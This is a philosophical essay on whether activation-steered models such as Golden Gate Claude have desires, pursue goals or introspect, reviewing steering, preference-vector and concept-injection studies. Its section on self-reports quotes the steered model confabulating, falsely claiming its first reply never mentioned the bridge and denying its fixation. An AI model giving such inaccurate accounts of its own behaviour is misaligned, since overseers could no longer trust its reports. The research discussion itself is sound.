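The answer is clearest on Timothy Schroeder's learning-based account, which holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Golden Gate Claude's weights did not change while people talked to it, so it did no such learning and, on this account, had no desire for the bridge. A model undergoing reinforcement learning would be a harder case, although its scores come from a person or another program and not obviously from anything the model represents. Few people would arrive at Schroeder's theory by reflecting on what they mean by "want", since it allows a creature that can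 neither move nor feel to have desires.

### What an intention would add

An *intention* is a commitment to an end that guides an agent's choice of means and leads it to try another when one fails. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that this makes intention more than a strong desire. A woman can want to see the bridge on Saturday and also want to stay at home without being irrational. Once she intends to go, she looks up buses, turns down a lunch invitation and finds another route if the road is closed. Her intention ends when she has seen the bridge.

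Golden Gate Claude kept bringing up the bridge because of the clamp, not because it had formed an intention to do so. The clamp's effect also doesn't weaken once the model has mentioned the bridge, whereas we would expect it to weaken if mentioning the bridge had been the aim. An intention to talk about the bridge at all times would have no end point, like a vegetarian's policy of never eating meat. But a vegetarian's policy shows in how she handles obstacles, for example by calling the restaurant in advance or bringing her own sandwich. Evidence that Golden Gate Claude had such an intention would have to show it handling obstacles to talking about the bridge in a similar way.

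In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make a much more general case against intentions in language models. They argue that words need certain kinds of intentions behind them to have a literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right kinds. If they are right, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" had no literal meaning when the model produced it, so it was neither true nor false.

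Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, are more open to the possibility that language models have intentions. They point out that beliefs, desires and intentions would explain how a model can do what it seems to do in some cases, which is use a new name to refer to something. The steered model does not help settle this dispute, because an unsteered model would have or lack these intentions just as much.

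### Whether talk of desire predicts the behaviour

Most people consider several signs together when judging whether someone has a desire. Holistic theories do the same, and require enough of the usual signs to be present. Functionalists look for an internal state that plays enough of the usual roles, and in a steered model we at least know which state to examine. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* sets out a method of this kind. A researcher lists the typical functions of beliefs, desires and intentions, and labels a state a desire if it fits the list for desires and neither of the others.

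A desire should affect what the model writes and combine with the model's beliefs to select means. The clamped bridge feature does the first, but there is no evidence that it does the second. The paper also argues that what it calls "ecological worries" undermine the use of such tools in standard cases. A feature at ten times its highest recorded activation is far from the model's normal working conditions.

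According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The system does not need any particular internal state. Lederman and Mahowald emphasise that very simple creatures could qualify and that the view does not presuppose consciousness or intelligence. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply the same approach in a 2025 paper on what ChatGPT wants.

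Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version. Dennett calls a pattern real if it lets us describe some data more efficiently than by listing every detail. In the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules, a shape called a glider travels across the grid. Someone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be without working out every cell. Desires are real in the same way if attributing them lets us predict behaviour efficiently, accurately and in a wide range of conditions, and better than a description of the machinery does.

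Golden Gate Claude displays some real pattern, since two users would both soon learn to expect it to bring up the bridge. Keeling and Street compare chatbots with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. But two castaways who separately tried to predict Wilson's moods would have no reason to agree, because the ball does nothing that could correct them.

One possible explanation of that pattern is that the model desires to talk about the bridge. Another is that this is Claude with the concept of the bridge turned up very high. Both explanations are short, and both predict that the bridge will appear in an answer about money. The second also makes sense of a model that calls itself the bridge or mixes the bridge into a recipe, while a desire to talk about the bridge would more naturally lead to conversation about it. Keeling and Street allow for cases like this.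 When a user tells a model "You are a pirate" and it produces pirate clichés, they think the instruction and the model's training to predict text may explain the clichés perfectly well without a pirate's psychology.

An interpretationist can still attribute other desires to the model. A desire to help the user would explain why it answered a question about $10 with a way to spend $10, and the clamp explains why it suggested a bridge toll. This description seems the most useful to me because it treats the fixation as interference with what the model was otherwise doing.

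The same argument does not rule out human desires. A neuroscientist could describe Nora, who is making tea, as Nora with her tea circuits turned up. But that description would not predict that she will try the corner shop when the supermarket is shut, unless it included what she believes about shops and what she is trying to get. If a steered model took similar detours to reach its subject, describing the clamp would no longer be enough to predict its behaviour, and an interpretationist should change her mind about whether it has a desire.

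The evidence is also unsettled for language models in general. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that these models meet key conditions for having internal representations, but find the data on stable dispositions to act inconclusive.

### The network, the character or the conversation

The name "Golden Gate Claude" could refer to a network, meaning the weights and the computation that runs on them, or to the character that seems to be speaking. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described language models as playing roles. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) similarly proposes that a network first learns from human writing to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant is then roughly like a character in a story that the network generates.

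On this picture, Anthropic changed something in the author, and the change showed up in the character. Suppose a film's detective drinks the same beer in every scene because the studio has a deal with a brewery. Within the story, the detective presumably likes the beer. The screenwriter may hate it, and someone at the brewery wanted it there. The character in Golden Gate Claude's answers may count as fond of the bridge in the same way, but only Anthropic's researchers clearly intended the bridge to recur.

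The comparison assumes that being fond of something in a story is different from really being fond of it. Keeling and Street accept this for human role play. When two friends play Dungeons & Dragons as a queen and a bard, attributing desires to the queen helps us predict the game, but we can predict it at least as well from what the players want and believe about their characters, so the queen and the bard are not two additional minds.

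Keeling and Street think chatbots are different because the network is not a separate mind playing the character. Many copies or versions of the network may contribute to one conversation. They also cite evidence from Marks and colleagues that, outside conversations between a user and an assistant, trained models behave much as they did before they were trained to play the Assistant, and that psychology does not help explain this behaviour. If no separate mind is playing the character, the psychology that predicts the character's behaviour must belong to the character itself. Keeling and Street do not claim that such a character is conscious, and their argument assumes that interpretationism is plausible.

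Jonathan Birch, whose 2025 paper Keeling and Street answer, thinks the lasting character is an illusion. Ten steps in a conversation might run on ten copies of the model in ten data centres, connected only by the text so far, which would leave nobody to have a lasting interest. Keeling and Street reply that the character exists in the conversation, not in any one copy, so another copy with the same dispositions can continue it. This reply works reasonably well for Golden Gate Claude if every copy had the same clamp. A conversation that moved from a clamped copy to an ordinary one would probably lose the fixation, even though the earlier text remained.

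Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also argues that users talk to virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads. He calls these entities quasi-agents and says they have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. "Quasi" means that their behaviour can be interpreted as showing beliefs and desires, whether or not these are genuine. On his view, each visitor to Golden Gate Claude met a different quasi-agent, which could have had its own quasi-desire about the bridge.

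Some users report something that fits this picture better than Golden Gate Claude's fixation on the bridge does. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, discusses people who believe that a new entity, perhaps with a name such as Aura and projects of its own, has emerged over weeks or months of conversation. Whatever Aura is, her history with one user shaped her, whereas Golden Gate Claude's fixation was present from the first reply and didn't depend on any user's history.

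It is also unclear whether the clamp gave Claude a new trait or replaced Claude with a different character. Keeling and Street think that a character can change gradually and remain the same one, as a growing child does. When a user's prompt abruptly and radically changes how a model behaves, they suggest that a new character may have replaced the old one. A Claude that believes it is a bridge may be such a case. If so, it would be misleading to say that Claude became obsessed with the bridge for a day, because the obsessed character would not be Claude.

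The choice of bearer matters most for the requirement that an interest last. If the bearer is a single conversation, its interest can last no longer than the conversation does, and a subject that turns up in a million separate conversations is a million brief preoccupations that share a cause in the network. Those conversations are evidence of one lasting interest only if the same character takes part in all of them. Keeling and Street regard a character that is latent in the weights as a merely potential mind until a conversation brings it out, which makes it hard to say what would have the interest between conversations.

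## Does a steered model pursue its subject or only mention it?

Golden Gate Claude's mentions of the bridge, however many, don't show that it pursued the bridge. That would take evidence of the kind of resourcefulness that the man with the radios lacked.

### Four marks of pursuit

Someone who pursues a goal typically uses different methods in different circumstances, tries another method when one fails, accepts hardship or loss to reach the goal, and plans ahead, which can include moving away from the goal for a while to reach it later. These are signs of pursuit rather than strict requirements, since a person whose goal is easy to reach may never need to show most of them.

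Suppose a shopper wants milk from the left-hand shelf of a supermarket aisle, and a trolley has a bad wheel that makes it drift left when pushed. Both end up at the left-hand shelf from many starting points. If an employee stacks boxes in front of the milk, the shopper walks round them, even if she has to turn right first, while the trolley hits them and stops.

Bringing up a subject in many different ways is therefore weak evidence by itself that a steered model is pursuing it. Golden Gate Claude got to the bridge from a question about money, a love story, a pelican and a pretzel recipe, but a constant push toward the bridge would also produce this variety. The variety would be stronger evidence if it depended on what worked, for example if the model had tried a new way of bringing up the bridge after a user ignored the old one.

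The advice to spend $10 on the bridge toll doesn't show that the steered model was pursuing the bridge. It names a means (the money) and an end (crossing the bridge), but the user had asked for a plan, and an ordinary model's suggestion to buy a sandwich would have the same structure. A plan to keep the conversation on the bridge would more likely show over several replies. For example, if the user asked about holidays in general, the model might recommend a hotel in San Francisco without mentioning the bridge, then bring it up when the user asked what to see nearby.

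The fixation made the pretzel recipe useless for making pretzels, but that does not show that the model accepted a worse answer in order to mention the bridge. Hiccups can ruin a wedding speech without the speaker choosing to hiccup. Evidence that the model accepted a worse answer would need a case in which it could have given a better one by leaving the bridge out, and in which its choice depended on how much worse the answer would be.

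*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post about the future of steering as a safety technique, says that Golden Gate Claude mentioned the bridge all the time, where it didn't belong, but did not manoeuvre conversations towards it in order to mention it as often as possible. Fiora Starlight, commenting on the post, remembers the model differently. She reports that it often tried to talk about other things and sometimes briefly succeeded, but that users could also get it into states where it seemed thrilled to be thinking about the bridge and wanted only to go on admiring it.

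Both observations are informal, without transcripts or counts. They are more compatible than they seem, because a model that tries to get away from a subject is not manoeuvring towards it. The thrilled states are harder to reconcile with this, but they consist of warm words about the bridge, which are poor evidence of desire.

### A game of not mentioning the bridge

One user did put an obstacle in the model's way. In *golden gate claude, round 1*, a transcript from May 24, 2024, riceissa (2024) proposed a game in which the model could not mention San Francisco or the Golden Gate Bridge for its next ten responses. The model accepted in a sentence that mentioned "the iconic San Francisco bridge" and suggested playing with other landmarks instead. The user insisted that the game be about the bridge.

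When the user asked how it was doing, the model talked about low fog and marine winds blowing through the bay area. The user then asked who it was, and the model brought up San Francisco's landmarks and lost the round. In the second round, the user asked where it was located. The model said it couldn't say, then mentioned a bright orange colour and churning fog, which it described as "hints that I am not located anywhere near San Francisco". The user ruled that even a denial counted as a mention. In the third round, the model described a Pacific coastline and then named the bridge. It concluded that it might as well embrace the bridge, since it couldn't avoid it.

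The hints in the second round are probably the best evidence that Golden Gate Claude changed its approach when one failed, but a constant push can also produce hints. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bridge's name and four related words, such as "fog" and "orange", would each have a probability of 1 in 100,000 at each token without steering. Steering adds 6 to the log-odds of all five, and the rule against the name subtracts 5 from the log-odds of the name alone. In a reply of 60 tokens, the name then has about a 0.2% chance of appearing, while at least one of the related words has about a 62% chance. The reply will often look like an attempt to get around the rule, although the calculation includes no such attempt.

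What happened next favours the push. Somebody who was smuggling in hints would have a reason to make them subtler once the user had tightened the rule, but the model went straight to the forbidden name. It also had easier ways to keep the bridge in the conversation. It could have declined to play, and it had little reason to suggest other landmarks. (That suggestion isn't an escape from the bridge either, since landmarks are close to it in subject.)

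This is one conversation with one user, and losing the game had no consequences for the model. A model that is bad at following rules might also be bad at pursuing a goal, so its clumsiness does not prove that it had no goal. Still, the transcript looks more like a model mentioning its subject than one pursuing it.

### When a model gets back to the question

Starlight's report that Golden Gate Claude sometimes tried to talk about other things suggests that the user's task was still having an effect. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, systematically studied whether a model can return to the user's question while the steering is still on. They call such a return endogenous steering resistance.

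They used 38 how-to prompts, on tasks such as folding a fitted sheet or calculating a probability. For each prompt, they chose autoencoder features at random, after excluding the 100 most active in the model's ordinary answers to it. They also excluded features with abstract labels, because a model has more trouble detecting a drift into a diplomatic tone, for example, than into Hawaiian tourism. They then added a fixed multiple of the chosen feature's direction at every token of the answer.

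McKenzie and colleagues set the steering strength separately for each feature, aiming for an average relevance score of 30 out of 100 on first attempts. Without steering, the models averaged around 90. A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored relevance and divided each answer into attempts. It counted a new attempt only where the steered model explicitly started again with words like "wait, that's not right".

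In one example, the researchers asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probability while they amplified a feature for body positions. Its first attempt, about standing, sitting and lying down, scored 0. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave an explanation of probability that scored 75. The new explanation still contained an out-of-place reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

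Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its 4,877 steered answers. About half of these restarts, or 3.8% of all steered answers, led to a better attempt. The other four models, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, all stayed below 1%. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 answers. The table gives the main results for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Condition | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
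|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, with an instruction to watch for drift | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| Steering, with 26 selected features silenced | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, with 26 random features silenced | 7.9% | 4.2% |

McKenzie and colleagues instructed the model to stop and force itself back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. This made restarts about four times as common, but about half of them still failed. The instruction may just have made restart phrases more likely, and the researchers do not conclude that it switched on an existing monitor inside the model. Similarly, after they trained Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

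The researchers found the 26 features by comparing answers paired with their own prompts to answers paired with the wrong prompts, then picking features whose activation differed. Clamping these features to zero cut restarts by 25% and successful restarts by 27%, while clamping random features that were about equally active cut neither. So the 26 features do contribute to restarting, but they don't look much like detectors for drifting off the subject. Roughly half were no more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones, and one of the most responsive has a label about acknowledgments sections in academic writing. On 20 new prompts, clamping all 26 to zero lowered successful restarts from 5.0% to 3.8%, but with about 240 answers in each condition, that is a difference of roughly three answers.

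There are also reasons to be cautious about comparing the models. The researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B at a layer they picked partly because resistance was easier to see there, and they acknowledge that this could introduce bias. They also can't say whether the larger model differed because of its size, architecture or training. They generated all the answers with a penalty on repeated tokens, which may have made it harder for any model to stay on the amplified subject.

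### Reading one's own mistakes

A model could restart because it detects something wrong with its internal activity, or because it reads what it has already written. McKenzie and colleagues tested the second possibility by giving an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic steered answers as the beginning of its own answer. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the excerpt, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. With steering on throughout, the model restarted on the same prompts in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

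Off-topic text is therefore enough to make the model restart, even if it doesn't detect the steering itself. Steering apparently makes it harder for the model to notice that the text is off topic or to act on it.

In the second control, the researchers tested whether the rest of the answer stays on the subject only because the corrected text is now part of the input. Using 447 episodes of resistance, they compared three kinds of steered text. A judge scored each for relevance, on a different scale from the one used in the main experiment.

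The steered model's text scored 8.7 when it had no helpful beginning. When the researchers first gave the model an on-topic passage, written without steering and the same length as its own corrected text, the continuation scored 30.4. The text the model wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5. The supplied passage thus accounts for a little under half of the corrected text's advantage over the baseline (21.8 of 45.8 points), so recent on-topic text helps a great deal but does not seem to explain all of the improvement.

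McKenzie and colleagues offer several explanations for the rest. The model's own correction may be a better guide than a generic on-topic passage, or correcting itself may activate other internal mechanisms. The gap may also be partly a selection effect, because the study counts an episode as resistance only if the later attempt scores higher than the first. If all 447 episodes met that definition, the corrected texts were selected for having improved scores, unlike the continuations they were compared with.

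The restart is still a correction. A woman writing to her landlord about a leak may notice only on rereading that she has drifted on to the neighbours, but she is still pursuing her complaint when she crosses that part out. Something in the steered model also changes course when the first attempt fails, and it does so to answer the user's question. The clearest sign of the second mark of pursuit in a steered model is therefore evidence that it pursues the task it was given, not the subject that the researchers amplified.

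The pull towards a subject can thus compete with a task, much as an intrusive thought does in a person. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* makes the same comparison, and points out that people mostly don't act on mild intrusive thoughts. Llama-3.3-70B was less successful at resisting the pull. Explicit recovery was clearly rare, though 3.8% is not exactly the share of derailed answers that recovered, because some of the other answers never left the question and the judge would have missed a silent return to it.

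This kind of competition doesn't require the model to have desires. In a small experiment described in the same forum post, the author asked Google's Gemma 3 models what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon) while steering them towards the word "owl". Smaller models gave the wrong answer at some strengths, while the larger ones became incoherent before they called it an owl. The author suspects that larger models store such facts more redundantly, which makes them harder to override with simple steering. If that is right, the correct answer persists because the model has several ways of producing it, which doesn't require any aversion to owls.

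### Steering that changes choices

Researchers can also steer a model's choices, which are closer to desires than a change of subject is. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave two open models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks and let them choose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included maths problems, ordinary requests and harmful requests.

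From the choices they calculated a utility for each task, which is a score that is higher the more readily the model picks that task over others. They then looked for a direction in the model's activity that predicts the score:

predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the model's activity at the end of the task's text, b is a constant, and w is a list of weights that the researchers fitted to the data and call the preference vector. On tasks not used in the fitting, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

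The bridge feature and the preference vector are both directions, but they represent different kinds of thing. Gilg and colleagues illustrate the difference with an ice cream, which a mind can represent as cold or as good. The bridge feature is like "cold" because it represents what a text is about, while the preference vector is supposed to be like "good". They show that the vector's score for a task changes when the model's preferences change, even though the task stays the same. After an instruction such as "you adore cheese", tasks about cheese scored higher, and the shifts in score correlated at about 0.95 with the shifts in what the models chose. When Gemma was instructed to play an evil character, its scores for harmful tasks rose above its scores for harmless ones, reversing the usual order.

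The steering experiment tested only Gemma, on 150 pairs of tasks. The researchers added the preference vector at the tokens of one task and subtracted it at the tokens of the other, at a strength of at most 6% of the average length of the model's activation vectors at the steered layer. At full strength, and not counting refusals, the model chose a task about 1% of the time when steered against it and about 99% of the time when steered towards it. The preference vector had a similar effect on pairs in which only one task was harmful. A random direction of the same strength had no effect.

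This effect is much more specific than the bridge feature's. A model that keeps mentioning the bridge while writing about pretzels has been distracted from its task, whereas Gemma chose a task and carried it out. If preferring a task means choosing it, the researchers changed a preference.

It is less clear that steering made the model pursue a task. Of the marks of pursuit, a choice between two tasks comes closest to testing whether the model will accept a loss. Gemma gave up a task it would otherwise have chosen, but the researchers had also lowered the value of that task, so by their measure giving it up was no longer a loss. When they steered only one task in a harmless pair, lowering its value still completely controlled the choice at high strengths, but raising it had only a small effect. They suggest that the model already valued most of these tasks highly, which left little room for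 an increase. The experiment didn't test the other marks, because the model made one choice and met no obstacle.

The preference vector may also represent something broader than liking. It distinguishes true statements from false ones in both models, although the researchers fitted it only to choices between tasks. A direction for something like "this is the right answer" could produce both results. Gilg and colleagues mention related work that found a single direction controlling a Qwen model's choices about value, sentiment and truth. They also found that steering can make the model choose a task that goes against the character described in the prompt, which is evidence that the vector doesn't only track obedience to that character.

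Anthropic has studied emotions in a similar way. According to Gilg and colleagues, Sofroniew and others (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about each emotion, then used the stories to identify 171 directions for emotion concepts in the model. Steering with these directions changed what the model wrote.

Gilg and colleagues found no comparable effect of steering on choices in a second large model, Qwen, with the methods they tried, even though the vector predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's. A direction can evidently predict a model's choices very well without giving researchers a way to control them. On Gemma, the vector fitted to the ordinary assistant also controlled the choices of six other characters the model was asked to play, moving the average chance of picking the favoured task from about 5% to about 95%. In open-ended conversation, the same steering appeared to make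 an evil character more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. What the vector amplified depended on the character the model was already playing, whereas clamping the bridge feature gives every conversation the same subject.

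## What a steered model says about its own fixation

In the conversation where Golden Gate Claude lost the game of not mentioning the bridge, the user asked it several times why the bridge kept coming up. Anthropic's researchers had clamped the feature, so we can compare the model's answers with the known cause. This is one transcript from one user, so it doesn't show how common each kind of answer was.

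In riceissa's transcript, the model opened by welcoming the user to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the user asked who it was, it said it was Claude, an AI made by Anthropic, and was "particularly fascinated" by the bridge. When the user asked why it was obsessed, it denied having any obsession or fixation and said it was just trying to be helpful and informative about landmarks. The user then asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, and it claimed that its first reply had not mentioned the bridge and that it had later decided to be whimsical and pretend to be in San Francisco. After losing a game for the third time, it said it clearly couldn't resist the bridge and would never get tired of admiring it.

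The clamp presumably stayed at the same value throughout, so the same intervention led the model to claim fascination, deny obsession and admit that it couldn't resist. None of its answers mentioned that anyone had changed its internal activity.

The claim about the first reply is false, as the user could see by scrolling up. The story about being whimsical looks like a *confabulation*, a sincere-sounding explanation of one's own behaviour that does not reflect its real cause. People do this too. A man who snaps at his daughter because he skipped lunch may sincerely blame her messy room, even though he walked past the same mess calmly yesterday.

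The denial is harder to assess. It was false if being obsessed means repeatedly returning to a subject, but it may well have been true if being obsessed means wanting to, since there is little evidence that the model wanted to return to the bridge. Even if the denial was true, it means little unless the model had some way of knowing that, and in its next answer the model misreported its own first message.

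### Four criteria for introspective awareness

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, sets out four criteria that a model's description of its internal state must meet to count as introspective awareness. The last column combines his examples with answers from the bridge transcript.

| Criterion | What it requires | An answer that falls short |
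|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | "My first reply didn't mention the bridge" |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state it describes were different | "I am a transformer-based language model", which a model can learn to say in training |
| Internality | The state affects the description inside the model, and not through text the model has already written | "I can't resist the bridge", after a whole conversation about the bridge |
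| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state as a state of its own before describing it | "I am thinking about love", when something merely pushes the model to write "love" |

Golden Gate Claude's final admission is the most accurate answer, but it doesn't show internality. By then the model's input included three lost rounds and a user pointing out each failure. Anyone could have reached the same conclusion from that text, without access to the model's internal activity. Lindsey describes this kind of case, in which a model steered to obsess about a concept may recognise its obsession after a few sentences. He regards the ability as useful, but not as introspection.

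The model's claim to be fascinated probably depended on the clamped feature, because Claude would be unlikely to introduce itself that way without it. But like the model's praise of the bridge, the claim could come from the admiring way people write about the bridge, whether or not the model had anything like fascination. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, discuss a general version of this worry, which Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing. An intervention may cause an accurate self-report by a route that doesn't go through the state the report describes.

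### Asking a model whether it notices an injected concept

Lindsey gets around this by asking a question that cannot be answered just by naming the injected concept. He tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials, then asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. Injecting the concept of bread should make the word "bread" more likely, but there is no obvious reason it should make the model say "yes, I detect an injected thought" unless something in the model responds to the intrusion.

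Lindsey computed a concept's activity pattern by recording the model's activity just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activity for the same request about other words. He did this for 50 randomly selected words. He then added a multiple of the pattern at one layer, starting just before the question and continuing through the reply. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and named the right concept. The order matters for internality, because a model that has already written "bread" could identify the concept by reading its own output.

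Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best strength and the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model. Guessing is unlikely to explain these successes, because no production model reported an injected thought in 100 control trials. Lindsey can only verify that the model detected the thought and named the concept correctly. When Opus 4.1 adds that the thought feels "overly intense", it may be embellishing.

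Fixation might also explain the successes. Injecting the concept of bread might incline the model to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought about bread is an easy way to do so. To test this, Lindsey told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could then talk about bread either way, but it still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, and it did not say yes more often.

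These prompts all explain that an injection might happen, but nobody told Golden Gate Claude this in riceissa's conversation. Lindsey came closer to that situation when he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Injection raised the rate of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. Claude 3 Sonnet, the model behind Golden Gate Claude, was one of the nine production models in the study and did not stand out as Opus 4 and 4.1 did. It is therefore unsurprising that Golden Gate Claude never volunteered the real cause of its bridge talk.

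### When the model talks about the concept without noticing it

At low strengths, the models usually reported no injected thought. Sometimes a model denied having one even though the concept affected its reply. When Lindsey injected "oceans", the model denied noticing an injected thought, then remarked that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Golden Gate Claude similarly denied having a fixation, then described imagining the sight of the bridge.

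At high strengths, the model becomes what Lindsey calls "consumed by the injected concept". With "vegetables", it lost its sense of identity and wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. With "dust", it claimed to perceive a faint speck of dust, and with "poetry", it ignored the question and wrote about poetry. Even stronger injections often produced garbled text. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, although this varied by concept.

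The steered model that called itself the Golden Gate Bridge seems to have been consumed in this sense. If so, steering strong enough to make a fixation obvious may also make the model worse at reporting it. The comparison is loose because clamping a feature and adding a concept vector use different scales, and Golden Gate Claude was still coherent enough to play a game.

Models also sometimes report an injected thought only after it has shown up in their answer. In one reply, Opus 4.1 denied detecting a thought, described its mental state as its "typical amphitheaters", wrote that this was odd and then reported the injection. This is much like the way steered models restart after drifting off a question, and in both cases the model may only be reading its own words.

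Another of Lindsey's experiments bears on the idea that a clamped model mistakes the conversation for one about the bridge. He injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence. All the models did both well above chance. Opus 4.1 could name a word related to the injected concept and still copy the sentence exactly. So at moderate strengths, an injected concept need not corrupt how the model reads the text. At higher strengths the model could still misread the text, which would explain "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" better than it would explain milder cases.

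A concept can also be active in a model without showing in its output. Lindsey told models to write a sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while not thinking about them. When told not to, most models still represented aquariums more strongly than unrelated concepts, though less strongly than when told to think about them. The concept faded by the final layer in Opus 4.1 but was still there in all the Claude 3 models, and Lindsey compares this persistence to a motor impulse. It might partly explain why a Claude 3 model was so bad at the game of not mentioning the bridge, although the clamp is probably the main reason.

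### Claiming a planted word as intended

Developers can write the start of a model's reply and let the model continue, which is called prefilling. Lindsey used prefilling to study what models say about their intentions. He showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled a random answer such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

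He then repeated the test but injected the concept of bread while the model read the sentence, before it reached the planted word. The model now disowned the word less often. It could claim that it had meant to say "bread" and make up an explanation for why bread had come to mind. In one example, Opus 4.1 began such an explanation, recognised that it was bizarre and backed away from it.

In control experiments, injecting a different word's concept did not have the same effect, nor did injecting the right concept during the later question. The concept therefore has to match the planted word and be present before the word appears. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in many of the other models. Lindsey concludes that the model compares the word with its own earlier activity, which normally carries a prediction of what it is about to say.

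An analogy helps explain what a steered model says about its intentions. Dan writes a shopping list, and his flatmate adds anchovies in a good imitation of his handwriting. At the checkout, Dan finds anchovies in his basket, looks at the list, and says he meant to buy them, probably for pasta. He isn't lying, and he has checked something relevant, since the list is usually good evidence of his intentions. It is poor evidence this time because someone else wrote on it.

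Steering similarly inserts a concept into the model's internal activity. Clamping the bridge feature keeps the concept of the bridge active at every token, including those before each mention of the bridge. If Claude 3 Sonnet made the same kind of check as Opus 4.1, a mention of the bridge would tend to match its earlier activity, and the model would treat the mention as its own. This could explain Golden Gate Claude's claim that it had decided to be whimsical, but nobody has tested it on the bridge feature.

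In the experiment, Lindsey treats an intention as a representation of the output that the model predicts, which is much less than a commitment to an end. So when a model whose earlier activity contained "bread" sincerely says "I meant to", it may be right that the word was no accident, but this does not show that it was pursuing anything by saying it.

Later work gives a similar result for whole subjects. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Meta's Llama-3.1-70B open-ended prompts, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. The trained model usually settled on the same few subjects, which the researchers interpret as a commitment made before its first word. They then asked it whether somebody had prefilled the start of its answer.

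As a model reads, it stores numbers for each token, and later tokens draw on these through attention. Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the stored numbers for an open question with those for a specific request, such as one to describe haggis. If they had prefilled an answer about haggis, this made the model accept it as its own. In the five subject areas where the model reliably detected such prefills, its probability of reporting one was 56% to 99% before the replacement. Afterward, it was below 1% in four areas and 16% in the fifth.

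The swap also worked in the other direction. The model chose a food freely and wrote about it, and the researchers then changed the stored question to one about haggis. The model then said that somebody had prefilled its answer, disowning a subject it had chosen itself. The researchers could induce this in all eight subject areas they tried, in some cases by making the swap only after the model had finished its answer. When asked whether it meant to discuss a subject, the model apparently works out the answer at that point. The experiment used one model and simple prompts, but it suggests that a model owns or disowns a subject according to whether the text matches a stored record, which researchers can alter.

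### Noticing that something is odd, but not what

Outsiders cannot repeat Lindsey's tests on Claude because Anthropic doesn't give them access to Claude's internal activity, so the later studies use open models. In the largest of these replications, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for over 87,000 trials in the main experiment.

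Both models detected some injections and gave no false positives, although there were few control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). Among coherent replies, Qwen reported an injected thought between 3.6% and 53.9% of the time, depending on the layer, and named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. Llama's rates peaked at 31.7% for reporting an injected thought and 12.9% for naming the right concept.

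When the models named a specific but incorrect concept, they mostly chose common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. "Apple" made up 74.8% of these guesses for Qwen and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect wrong guesses to be close to it in meaning, for example "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but cannot identify it, and so make up the content.

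A model's ability to detect an injection can change separately from its ability to name the injected concept. When the injection stopped at the end of the question, Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but it mentioned the injected concept much less often if the injection was at a later layer. When the injection continued into the reply, Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words in, while correct ones took between about 15 and 43 words, depending on the layer. Steering seems to need time to move the model from its default guess to the injected concept.

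Golden Gate Claude named the right subject, but on this account, steering can make a model name the subject without recognizing it. A steered model may say "bridge" rather than "apple" simply because the steering is already strong enough to determine its answer.

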